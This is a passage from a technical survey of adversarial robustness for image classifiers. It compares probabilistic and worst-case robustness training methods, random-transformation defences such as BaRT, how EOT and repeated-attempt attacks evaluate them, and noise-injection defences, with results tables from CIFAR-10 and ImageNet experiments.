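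Their claim that PGD's examples lack variety is weaker. On an ordinary network, examples from ADT's learned distribution were an average l2 distance of 1.95 apart, against 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. But two uniformly random points in the allowed set are about 1.42 apart, so PGD's examples are not bunched together, which fits what Mądry and colleagues found with their 100,000 restarts.

### Probabilistic and worst-case robustness

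ADT samples its perturbations, but its target is still the worst case. Probabilistic robustness is a different target. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a noise distribution $p$, it is

$$\text{PR}(x)=P_{\delta\sim p}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

An image's worst-case robustness is 1 if no allowed change to it fools the network, and 0 otherwise. If one in a thousand allowed changes fools the network, the image's probabilistic robustness under uniform noise is 99.9%, but its worst-case robustness is 0.

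Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, built a training objective from this idea, the statistically robust risk. It is the average loss over both images and noise:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big].$$

Minimising it is the same as training on noisy images without an attacker, as in the previous section. One noisy copy per image is enough, because errors in the estimates for individual images average out over a large dataset.

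Their CIFAR-10 experiment shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. They used uniform noise and seven-step PGD, and averaged the results over five runs. The noise levels below are approximate because the original figures are for rescaled inputs.

| Training | Clean | Noise up to 8/255 | Noise up to 25/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
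| Noise up to 8/255 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Noise up to 25/255 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Networks trained on noise were the most accurate under that noise but had almost no accuracy under attack. PGD training gave good accuracy under both, even though its attacks never exceeded 8/255 and the stronger noise reached 25/255. Under each type of noise, the PGD-trained network was 3.8 to 4.3 points less accurate than the network trained on that noise, and it took about six times as long to train.

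Robustness to noise also carries over better from training images to new ones than robustness to attacks does. The PGD-trained network withstood attacks on 67.3% of training images but only 40.1% of test images, a gap of 27 points. Under noise, no network in the experiment had a gap of more than nine points. Wang, Webb and Rainforth give a theoretical reason. Their bound on this gap for noise grows with the logarithm of the network's width, while a known complexity measure for worst-case training grows at least with the square root of the number of inputs.

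### Tolerating a small share of errors

The average loss can be low even when the network fails badly on rare perturbations. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, therefore set a tolerance $\rho$ and require the network to classify each image correctly under random noise with probability at least $1-\rho$. For a general loss, they replace the maximum with the $\rho$-essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$.

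Suppose 100 changes are equally likely, and 95 give a loss of 0.2, four give 1.0 and one gives 6.0. The average loss is 0.29 and the maximum is 6.0. With $\rho=0.02$, the $\rho$-essential supremum is 1.0, because only one of the 100 changes gives a higher loss.

This quantity is hard to minimise directly, so Robey and colleagues use an upper bound from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the changes, here $(6.0+1.0)/2=3.5$. It has a convenient form:

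$$\text{CVaR}=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E_{\delta\sim p}\big[\max(L-\alpha,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For each batch, the trainer draws random perturbations, adjusts the threshold $\alpha$ for each image until about a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it, and updates the weights using only those losses. It never computes a gradient with respect to the image.

On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues used uniform noise up to 8/255. The fourth column below is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under at least 99% of the noise. The last column is that share divided by clean accuracy.

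| Training | Clean | PGD attack | Correct under 99% of noise | Relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% | 83.9% |
| Noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% | 84.1% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% | 97.6% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% | 94.4% |

The method beat PGD training by 6.2 points on its own measure and kept nearly all of its clean accuracy. Robey and colleagues present it as a bridge between average-case and worst-case training, but on CIFAR-10 it withstood fewer PGD attacks than the ordinary network did. Plain noise training made no difference in this experiment, although in Wang, Webb and Rainforth's experiment it raised accuracy under noise of about the same size by three points.

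When a network has many inputs, tolerating even very rare errors requires much less robustness than tolerating none. For the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs in the first section, the worst change lowers the score by 96 times the standard deviation that uniform noise produces. The worst 1% of random changes lower it by at least 2.3 standard deviations, and the worst one in a billion by at least about 6. A network that tolerates one error in a billion draws therefore needs only about 6% of the margin that worst-case robustness requires. Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for two overlapping Gaussian classes. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, but with a tolerance of exactly zero it does not.

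### AT-PR: looking for the widest dangerous region

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, kept the attacker but changed its goal. Their method, AT-PR, looks for the adversarial example in the middle of the largest region where every point is adversarial. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) states the objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;\text{PR}(x+\delta,\,k)=0}k\Big],$$

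where $\text{PR}(x+\delta,k)=0$ means that the network is wrong everywhere within a distance $k$ of the attacked image. Suppose an image has a narrow region where the loss reaches 6 and a wide one where it reaches only 2. PGD favours the narrow region because its loss is higher. AT-PR favours the wide one, which random noise is more likely to hit. To find it, the trainer runs PGD from several starting points and then searches for the decision boundary around each result.

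AT-PR's gains are modest. The comparison that accompanies PAT covers two networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In it, AT-PR's probabilistic robustness under the strongest noise was 0.3 to 2.6 points higher than that of PGD training, but its accuracy under PGD attack was 1.0 to 6.5 points lower.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods across 229 trained models, seven datasets and ten architectures. Ordinary adversarial training usually improved both kinds of robustness more than the methods designed for noise, but those methods had better clean accuracy and smaller gaps between training and test results.

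This seems to contradict Robey and colleagues, whose method beat PGD training under noise. The results may disagree partly because robustness can be measured in different ways. Under noise, their method is more accurate than PGD training on the full test set (88.55% to 82.32%), but PGD training is ahead on the images that each network classifies correctly without noise (about 97.6% to 94.4%, as the last column of the table shows). A network with low clean accuracy can look very robust on the second measure, which excludes the clean images it misclassifies.

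### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, describe adversarial examples as draws from the product of two distributions. One favours images $x'$ close to the original $x$, and the other favours images with a high loss:

$$p_{\text{dis}}(x')\propto e^{-c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2},\qquad p_{\text{vic}}(x')\propto e^{c_2L(x')},\qquad p_{\text{adv}}\propto p_{\text{dis}}\,p_{\text{vic}}.$$

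The factor $e^{c_2L}$ has the same form as the ideal distribution in ADT, with $c_2$ in place of $1/\lambda$. PAT penalizes distance from the original input instead of setting a hard limit on it, as ADT does.

To sample from $p_{\text{adv}}$, PAT uses Langevin dynamics, a method from physics that combines gradient steps with random jolts. For each image, the trainer does the following:

1. Start from a completely random image.
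2. Add a little Gaussian noise.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers $c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2-c_2L(x')$, which pulls the image back towards the original and pushes its loss up.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a total of 100 rounds.

If the steps are small and the noise is scaled to match them, the chain visits each image in proportion to its probability under $p_{\text{adv}}$.

### What the lower bound says

The theory gives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness when the noise comes from $p_{\text{dis}}$. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir write it in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p_{\text{dis}}$ and $p_{\text{vic}}$, with the idea that pushing the two distributions apart leaves less room for adversarial examples. Most of the terms cancel, though, and what remains is

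$$\text{PR}(x)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mathbb E_{x'\sim p_{\text{dis}}}[L(x')]}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest loss that a misclassified image can have. This is Markov's inequality: if every error costs at least $\gamma$, errors can't be more frequent than the average loss divided by $\gamma$. A misclassified image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so $\gamma$ is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.3 under noise therefore guarantees a probabilistic robustness of at least 57%.

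To improve this bound, the trainer has to lower the average loss under plain noise, which Wang, Webb and Rainforth already did without an attacker. PAT's exact estimator has the same effect. It draws samples from $p_{\text{adv}}$ and weights each in proportion to $e^{-c_2L}$, which cancels the factor $e^{c_2L}$ that made harmful samples more likely. With the published value $c_2=0.42$, a change with a loss of 5 is drawn 8.2 times as often as an equally distant change with a loss of 0, but each draw gets 8.2 times less weight. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that the estimate converges to the gradient of training on plain noise as the number of samples per image grows. In its exact form, PAT is therefore noise training with extra computation, and noise training left Wang, Webb and Rainforth's networks with at most 3% accuracy under attack.

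The version that they ran is different. It draws one sample per image and compares weights across the batch, where an exponent as large as $c_2$ would drive the weights of hard images towards zero and leave the network training mostly on easy ones. They therefore replaced $c_2$ in the weights with a smoothing factor of $\beta=0.001$:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\beta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta L_j}}.$$

Two samples whose losses differ by 5 now get weights only 0.5% apart, since $e^{-0.005}=0.995$. The weights no longer cancel the preference for harmful samples. The appendix proves that for large batches, this version minimises

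$$\frac1{\kappa}\log\mathbb E_{x'\sim p_{\text{dis}}}\big[e^{\kappa L(x')}\big],\qquad \kappa=c_2-\beta,$$

with slightly less weight on vulnerable images. The larger $\kappa$ is, the more the worst samples count. It is 0.419 with the weights and 0.42 without them. The corresponding bound on probabilistic robustness still holds, but it is looser than the one for plain noise.

### The results and the clash between the two measures

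Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50-2 for 100 epochs. They measured worst-case accuracy with 20-step PGD and a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack at 8/255, and probabilistic robustness with 100 random draws per image at noise scales from 0.1 to 0.2. The largest scale is more than six times the PGD budget. These are some of the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Noise scale 0.1 | Noise scale 0.2 |
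|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| Clean logit pairing | 83.23% | 44.11% | 95.37% | 78.77% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| PAT without weights | 82.96% | 32.15% | 94.86% | 79.81% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

PAT had higher probabilistic robustness than all earlier training methods at every noise scale, for both networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its lead over PGD training was only 0.3 points at scale 0.1 but grew to 3.6 at scale 0.2. However, it lost 13.3 points of accuracy under PGD. Clean logit pairing, an older method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for pairs of images, achieved about half of PAT's gain at scale 0.2 and lost only 1.7 points under PGD.

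Probabilistic robustness is higher than clean accuracy in most rows, including by 13 points for PAT at scale 0.1, so it is almost certainly measured only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate for all test images. At scale 0.2, this estimate is 66.5% for PAT, 65.6% for clean logit pairing and 63.2% for PGD training. PAT still leads, but its margin over clean logit pairing falls from 1.9 points to 0.9.

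The comparison lacks the most obvious baseline, a network trained on random noise of the same scale. The theory suggests this baseline, and training it takes one forward-backward pass per image, compared with 11 for PGD training with ten attack steps and 101 for PAT.

### Whether the weights explain the gains

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir say that the weights stop the network from concentrating on extreme adversarial examples, and that this explains both the better probabilistic robustness and the lower accuracy under PGD. Their own ablation contradicts the explanation for the lower accuracy, because accuracy under PGD was even lower without the weights, at 32.15%. The cause of the 13-point drop was therefore already present in the sampling.

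Most of the gain under noise also came from parts of PAT other than the weights. At noise scale 0.2, PAT without the weights scored 2.8 points higher than PGD training, and the weights added another 0.8. On the other three combinations of network and dataset, adding the weights changed the score by +2.9, −0.1 and +3.1 points.

Weights that differ by half a percent seem unlikely to produce a gain of three points. In a batch of 256 images, they change each image's share of the gradient by a fraction of a percent, far less than the change from one random batch to the next. Such a small change can still alter the course of a training run, but so can a different random seed, and the result would be just as hard to predict.

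The results of the other ablations also look like this kind of variation. Adding the same weights to PGD training raised probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2 by 3.2 points for the larger network on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by 1.1 points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy in the CIFAR-100 test fell from 49.55% to 44.87%, a surprisingly large effect for nearly equal weights. With FGSM training on the larger network, adding the weights raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 42.63%. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute the irregular FGSM results to the attack's lack of exploration. A simpler explanation for the jump is that catastrophic overfitting occurred only in the run without the weights.

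The paper doesn't report error bars or the number of seeds, so we can't tell from its tables whether the differences come from the weights or from chance. Repeating PAT with and without weights over five seeds would separate the two. Testing with AutoAttack, which the paper doesn't use, could lower all the worst-case figures, but a 13-point gap under the same PGD attack is hard to dismiss.

### What the Langevin sampler does with the published settings

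The appendix suggests another explanation for both results. PAT uses a step size of 0.3 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Sampling from $p_{\text{adv}}$ with that step size would require a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times0.3}\approx0.77$, about 775 times as large. PAT adds so little noise that its chain is very nearly plain gradient descent.

Each step shrinks the distance to the original image by 18%, so after 100 steps almost nothing remains of the random starting image. The chain settles where the pull of the distance term balances the push of the loss:

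$$x'\approx x+\frac{c_2}{2c_1}\nabla_x L(x')=x+0.7\,\nabla_x L(x').$$

The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 per colour value, less than half a brightness level. Random starts could still change the result if the loss surface has several points where the perturbation can settle. Otherwise, each draw gives almost the same perturbation.

Adding the full amount of noise would cause a different problem, because the samples would be close to random static. With the published $c_1=0.3$, $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.29, while colour values only run from 0 to 1. Before the loss term has any effect, a black value would be 74% as likely to become white as to stay black. The lower bound would then give no useful information about the much milder noise in the tests.

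In practice, PAT resembles adversarial training with a penalty on the l2 size of the change and no l-infinity limit. A gradient of length 1 gives a change with an l2 size of 0.7, whereas an l-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make changes with an l2 size of up to 1.74. Training on PAT's changes would plausibly leave a network weaker against l-infinity PGD. It could also help against noise, because a linear classifier's robustness to both Gaussian noise and l2 attacks depends on the ratio of its margin to the length of its weight vector. Training a network with ordinary l2 PGD would test this explanation, but the paper's PGD baseline uses only l-infinity attacks.

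### Which measure suits which use

Worst-case robustness is the right measure when someone is trying to cause an error and can compute or search for a harmful input. PAT's robustness to noise (80.62%) does not protect a malware filter or a face-recognition lock, because an attacker would not choose changes at random. Even random changes can succeed if the system allows many attempts. With a probabilistic robustness of 99%, an attacker who submits 100 independently perturbed copies has a 63% chance of causing at least one error.

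Probabilistic robustness is a suitable goal when nobody controls the perturbations, as with sensor noise in a car or differences between scanners in two hospitals. Wang, Webb and Rainforth compare two networks for diagnosing disease. The first withstands every small change on 80% of images, but random noise often fools it on the other 20%. The second withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, though fewer images are safe from an attacker. If the only threat is noise, the second network will misdiagnose fewer patients. Noise training is the natural first choice here because it takes no more computation than ordinary training.

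Someone still has to specify which noise to expect. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that training on stronger noise than the test used generally worked well, so the training noise may not need to match the test noise exactly. The choice matters more in evaluation, because a mild noise distribution can make any network look safe. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose searching a set of plausible distributions for the one that causes the most errors. They prove that the robustness measured this way always lies between worst-case robustness and robustness to any single distribution in the set.

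How strict the test is depends on the set of distributions. If the set includes distributions that put all their probability on one change chosen for each image, the measure becomes worst-case robustness, for the same reason that ADT collapses without its entropy term. For a camera whose noise does not depend on the scene, the evaluator can require one distribution for all images. This rules out changes tailored to a particular image, so the score can only stay the same or rise.

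## Random image transformations combined with adversarial training

ADT and PAT use randomness only during training. Other defences also randomly distort the image each time the network classifies it. Randomised smoothing does this with Gaussian noise, and the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) does it with up to ten operations in a row, such as blurring, swirling and JPEG compression. In its original evaluation, BaRT reached 36% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network. Stronger attacks later removed most of this robustness. A carefully tuned defence of the same type kept only 6% accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial training to random transformations raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 41%, but adversarial training alone reached 45%.

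### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, started with 25 transformations, each of which an attacker could defeat on its own. They expected that a single perturbation would rarely survive a long random sequence of them. For each image, BaRT works as follows:

1. Draw $k$ of the 25 transformations, without repeats.
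2. Put them in a random order.
3. Draw random settings for each one, such as the quality of the JPEG compression.
4. Apply them one after another, and classify the result.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists the main types of transformation, which also include added noise, zooming, colour changes, histogram equalisation and denoising. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of possible sequences of $k$ transformations chosen from $n$ as $n!/(n-k)!$. With $n=25$ and $k=10$, that is about 12 trillion, not counting the random settings.

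In NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a ResNet-50 with ten transformations had 65% accuracy on clean images and 36% under attack. With five transformations, the figures were 65% and 16%, and without any defence they were 76% and 0%. Raff and colleagues described the 36% as a 24-fold improvement over earlier work, in which an adversarially trained Inception v3 had 1.5% accuracy under attack. The ratio is so large mainly because that baseline was close to zero. Attacks that aimed for one particular wrong class never succeeded against ten transformations.

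Raff and colleagues took care in their evaluation, but the way they obtained gradients was its weak point. They used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws, and their attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers.

### Why the first test was too weak

Some transformations give an attacker no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the image usually has no effect on the output. Raff and colleagues therefore trained small networks to imitate the transformations and used the networks' gradients instead, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

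Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, compared this attack with one that uses exact gradients wherever they exist. They had to rebuild BaRT because Raff and colleagues could not release the original code or weights. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using an l-infinity budget of 16/255 and 40 PGD steps. The last three columns give accuracy under attack.

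| Transformations in the defence | Clean | Imitation networks | Transformations ignored | Exact gradients where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| Only the 21 with exact gradients | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |

Attackers fooled the defended network less often when they used the imitation networks than when they computed gradients as if the transformations did nothing. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, while cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel-wide image can move its contents much further. The imitation networks had also been trained on untransformed images, but during the attack most of them received images that other transformations had already changed. With ten transformations in a row, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

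The table also shows that the transformations without exact gradients added no measurable protection. The table's 25.2% cannot be compared directly with the original 36%, because choosing among ten classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000.

### A tuned defence and a less noisy attack

BaRT's weakness might have come from a poor choice of transformations, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the strongest defence of this type they could. They kept only transformations with usable gradients, replaced rounding with a smooth approximation, and ran an automated search over the settings. The final Imagenette version applied 14 transformations from a pool of 18 and averaged the predicted probabilities over 20 transformed copies of each image.

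Standard EOT lowered this defence's accuracy from 89.0% to 70.8%, which would have made the defence look like a major success, but a better attack lowered it to 6.3%. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy was 33.8% under standard EOT and 29.9% under the better attack.

Most of the improvements in the attack make the gradient less noisy or cope better with the noise. Standard EOT averages the losses of the transformed copies, whereas the new attack averages the network's outputs before computing the loss, much as SmoothAdv does with probabilities. It also uses momentum, which combines the current gradient with those from earlier steps. Finally, it applies the transformations in the same order to all the copies within one attack step. This makes the average gradient slightly wrong but more consistent, and this change alone reduced accuracy under standard EOT from 70.8%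 to 51.4%.

Even the better attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its success rate began to level off. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend at least a few thousand steps, whereas many evaluations of ordinary networks use 20 to 50.

AutoAttack was a weaker attack than standard EOT. Even with EOT added, it left accuracy at 85.5% on Imagenette and 61.1% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which makes sense for a network that always gives the same answer for the same image. But a random network may misclassify an image on one draw and classify it correctly on the next. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore poor evidence that a random defence works.

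### What adversarial training added

Sitawarin and colleagues then trained the tuned defence on adversarial examples from a 50-step version of their own attack. They compared it with ordinary networks trained with PGD or TRADES.

| Training | Imagenette clean | Imagenette attacked | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
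| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| PGD, no random transformations | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES, no random transformations | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |

Adversarial training greatly improved robustness only on CIFAR-10, though the abstract does not limit its claim to that dataset. The paper itself concludes that there was virtually no improvement on Imagenette, probably because 50 steps are too few to find strong adversarial examples against this defence, so the network trained on weak ones. Training with 1,000 steps might work, but Sitawarin and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try it.

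Adding the transformations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack by 28 points on Imagenette and four points on CIFAR-10, compared with PGD training alone. On Imagenette, the combination had higher clean accuracy than PGD training, but TRADES came within 1.4 points of it and was almost four times as robust. Although there is no sign on either dataset that the transformations improved robustness, the CIFAR-10 gap is less certain because the random defences were tested on only 1,000 images, which gives their accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points.

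### Why learning the transformations removes their protection

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that this type of defence has a built-in conflict. A network that has never encountered heavy random distortions makes many mistakes on them, so the defender trains it on distorted images. The training works by making the network invariant, meaning that it gives the same answer whichever distortion it receives. If the invariance were perfect, then for every input $x$ and every random transformation $t$,

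$$F(t(x)) = F(x).$$

The defended network would then behave exactly like the undefended one, and the attacker could ignore the transformations.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. The numbers are normally distributed around +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. The best undefended classifier uses only the sign of the input. The defence adds normally distributed noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The first two columns below come from the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, and the third is their product.

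| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Still correct after attack | Correct under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The middle column counts only inputs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. By this measure, the noise makes the classifier more robust, and retraining and voting then undo the gain. Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting, more invariance always means less robustness.

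The last column suggests something less favourable still, that the noise never helped. It made the classifier wrong on inputs that the attacker would have changed successfully anyway, so the middle column didn't count them. With a smaller attack budget of 0.5, the same formulas give 69% correct under attack without the defence, 61% with noise but no retraining, and 64% with noise and retraining. Noise helps at budgets above 1, but there the undefended classifier is wrong more than half the time under attack, so random guessing would do better.

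The example leaves out one way randomness can help a deep network. In the example, the decision boundary is a single point, and a majority vote returns it to its original position. In a deep network, a vote can also remove small regions of misclassified inputs, as in randomised smoothing. Training also encourages invariance only on images like those in the training set, so a transformation could still be useful if it left the answer unchanged on ordinary images but disrupted the perturbation on attacked ones. Whether BaRT's transformations do this has to be tested experimentally.

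### The experiments on invariance

Gao and colleagues tested a smaller version of BaRT, with up to six transformations, on Imagenette at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They attacked a ResNet-34 before and after fine-tuning it on transformed images, and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate also climbed as fine-tuning progressed, reaching nearly 100%.

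They found the same pattern with Gaussian noise. When its standard deviation was 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked on a network that had not trained on the noise, but they worked much more often after fine-tuning. These success rates again exclude images that the network misclassified before the attack, which may account for some of the apparent protection before fine-tuning. But the near-total success against fine-tuned BaRT does not depend on this exclusion, because the network classified over 90% of the images correctly before the attack.

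An attacker may not need to know which transformation the defender uses. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compared compression, colour reduction and several kinds of noise. When the attacker was unaware of the defence, each method restored accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 0% to about 85%, provided the distortion was the right size. But images designed to defeat Laplace noise also worked against the other methods. Accuracy fell to 24% under Gaussian noise, 39% under uniform noise, and between 3% and 25% under the three non-random methods.

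Dziedzic and Krishnan also conclude that perturbation defences offer almost no robustness to informed attackers unless the network trains on the perturbations, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. But the two papers measure robustness differently. Dziedzic and Krishnan measure accuracy on all test images, so a network scores badly if its own noise has made it useless. Their more successful defences also add noise inside the network as well as to the image.

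### When an evaluator needs EOT

Many random defences are so weak that an attacker doesn't need to average gradients. Gao and colleagues attacked a network that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. The attack succeeded on every image, both with ten PGD steps of five draws each and with 50 steps of one draw each.

They then repeated published attacks on older defences, this time without EOT. Athalye and colleagues had used 30,000 gradients per image to reach a 100% success rate against random rescaling and padding, but 200 were enough for the same result. Against random cropping, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time with 1,000 gradients instead of 30,000, although it needed much smaller steps. PGD can work without EOT because each step uses a new random draw, so many small steps average over the randomness.

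EOT becomes useful when the randomness is strong. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on ImageNet, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time using 100 steps with ten draws each, compared with 34.8% using 1,000 steps with one draw each, though both used 1,000 gradients. With half as much noise, PGD without EOT performed well if it ran for enough steps.

A successful attack without EOT is enough to show that a defence is weak, but a failed one is little evidence that the defence is robust. Sitawarin and colleagues show that even an attack with EOT can overestimate robust accuracy by more than 60 points. An evaluator should therefore increase the number of steps and draws until accuracy stops falling, and try less noisy losses.

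### Repeated attempts

These tests measure how often a random network is right on average, but some attackers need only one error. Suppose a fixed altered image fools the network on 10% of independent draws. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 tries is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{20} = 1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88.$$

The attacker only has to submit the same file again and doesn't need to compute any gradients. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

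Attackers make such repeated attempts when tries take little effort, failures carry little risk and one success is valuable. This may be true of someone uploading a banned image from disposable accounts, or a spammer sending the same message to thousands of inboxes, if the filter makes a fresh random draw each time. A system that locks after three failures, or stores its first decision about a file, allows far fewer repeats. The 88% figure also assumes that the draws are independent.

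Average accuracy does not measure how much repeated attempts help an attacker. If every attacked image fools the network on 10% of random draws, accuracy is 90% after one try but 12% after 20. If one image in ten always fools it and the others never do, accuracy stays at 90% after 20 tries. An evaluator therefore needs the error rate for each image. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged over ten random runs and did not study repeated attempts, so their figures are for an attacker with one try.

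### What averaging changes

The defender can make repetition less effective by classifying several randomly transformed copies of each image and taking a majority vote. The table shows the chance that an attacked image succeeds, assuming that all errors give the same wrong class.

| Share of draws that fool the network | No vote, 1 try | No vote, 20 tries | Vote of 11, 1 try | Vote of 11, 20 tries | Vote of 101, 1 try | Vote of 101, 20 tries |
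|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 88% | 0.03% | 0.6% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 40% | 40% | over 99.9% | 25% | 99.7% | 2% | 35% |
| 60% | 60% | over 99.9% | 75% | over 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Taking a majority vote over randomly transformed copies of an image almost eliminates the threat from images that fool the network on 10% of random draws, but makes images that fool it on more than half of draws more dangerous. With enough votes, the network is practically deterministic, and an attacker must find a change that works on more than half of the draws. Voting also multiplies the computation needed for every prediction by the number of copies.

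Images that are classified correctly in about 50% of noisy copies remain a problem even with many votes. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the predictions into votes of up to 100. At every vote size, accuracy under repeated attempts was lower than that of a version that reused the same noise for all predictions.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should count an attack as successful only if the average prediction is wrong, using enough samples to estimate that average accurately. This is reasonable if the deployed system averages as many samples. If the system decides after a single draw, the test should count an error on that draw.

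### Fixing the random seed

If a model reuses the same random numbers for every prediction, the same image always gets the same answer, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. This requires no extra computation. But an attacker who learns those numbers can target them directly, and randomized smoothing loses its robustness certificate, which depends on fresh noise.

Lucas and colleagues found that, in practice, PGD was equally successful against smoothing with fixed noise and with fresh noise once the vote included about five noisy copies, even though the attacker knew the fixed noise. They concluded that the robustness came from combining several predictions near the image, not from the randomness.

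The evidence is less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern. Cycling through two patterns gave 83%, and three were enough to match fresh noise. The 21-point loss from fixing the noise is substantial, although Lucas and colleagues emphasise that most of the robustness remains without randomness. The experiment can't show whether changing the noise makes the network harder to fool or only makes the attack less effective.

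Randomness may still help against an attacker who can't see inside the network and can make only a few queries. Gao and colleagues explain in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) that it adds noise to such an attacker's search. Apart from the certificates that smoothing provides, they found no evidence that random pre-processing works against attackers with full knowledge. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless there is a principled reason to include it. Lucas and colleagues recommend testing a fixed-seed copy of every random defence, which would show how much of its measured robustness depends on fresh random draws.

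## Random noise inside the network

Four methods published between 2018 and 2023 add noise to a network's weights, or to the values that pass between its layers, during both adversarial training and testing. Their papers report accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 that is 7 to 17 percentage points higher than with ordinary PGD training. In most of these tests, the attack used only one random draw to compute each gradient, which made it weaker than it could have been. When Roland Zimmermann re-tested one of the methods on another dataset with averaged gradients, its lead over adversarial training disappeared. In theory, a random classifier can outperform every fixed one only if there are three or more classes or the attacker is penalized for each change.

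### Parametric Noise Injection

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection* (PNI), let training decide how much noise each layer gets. Each time the network runs, every weight $v_i$ in layer $l$ becomes

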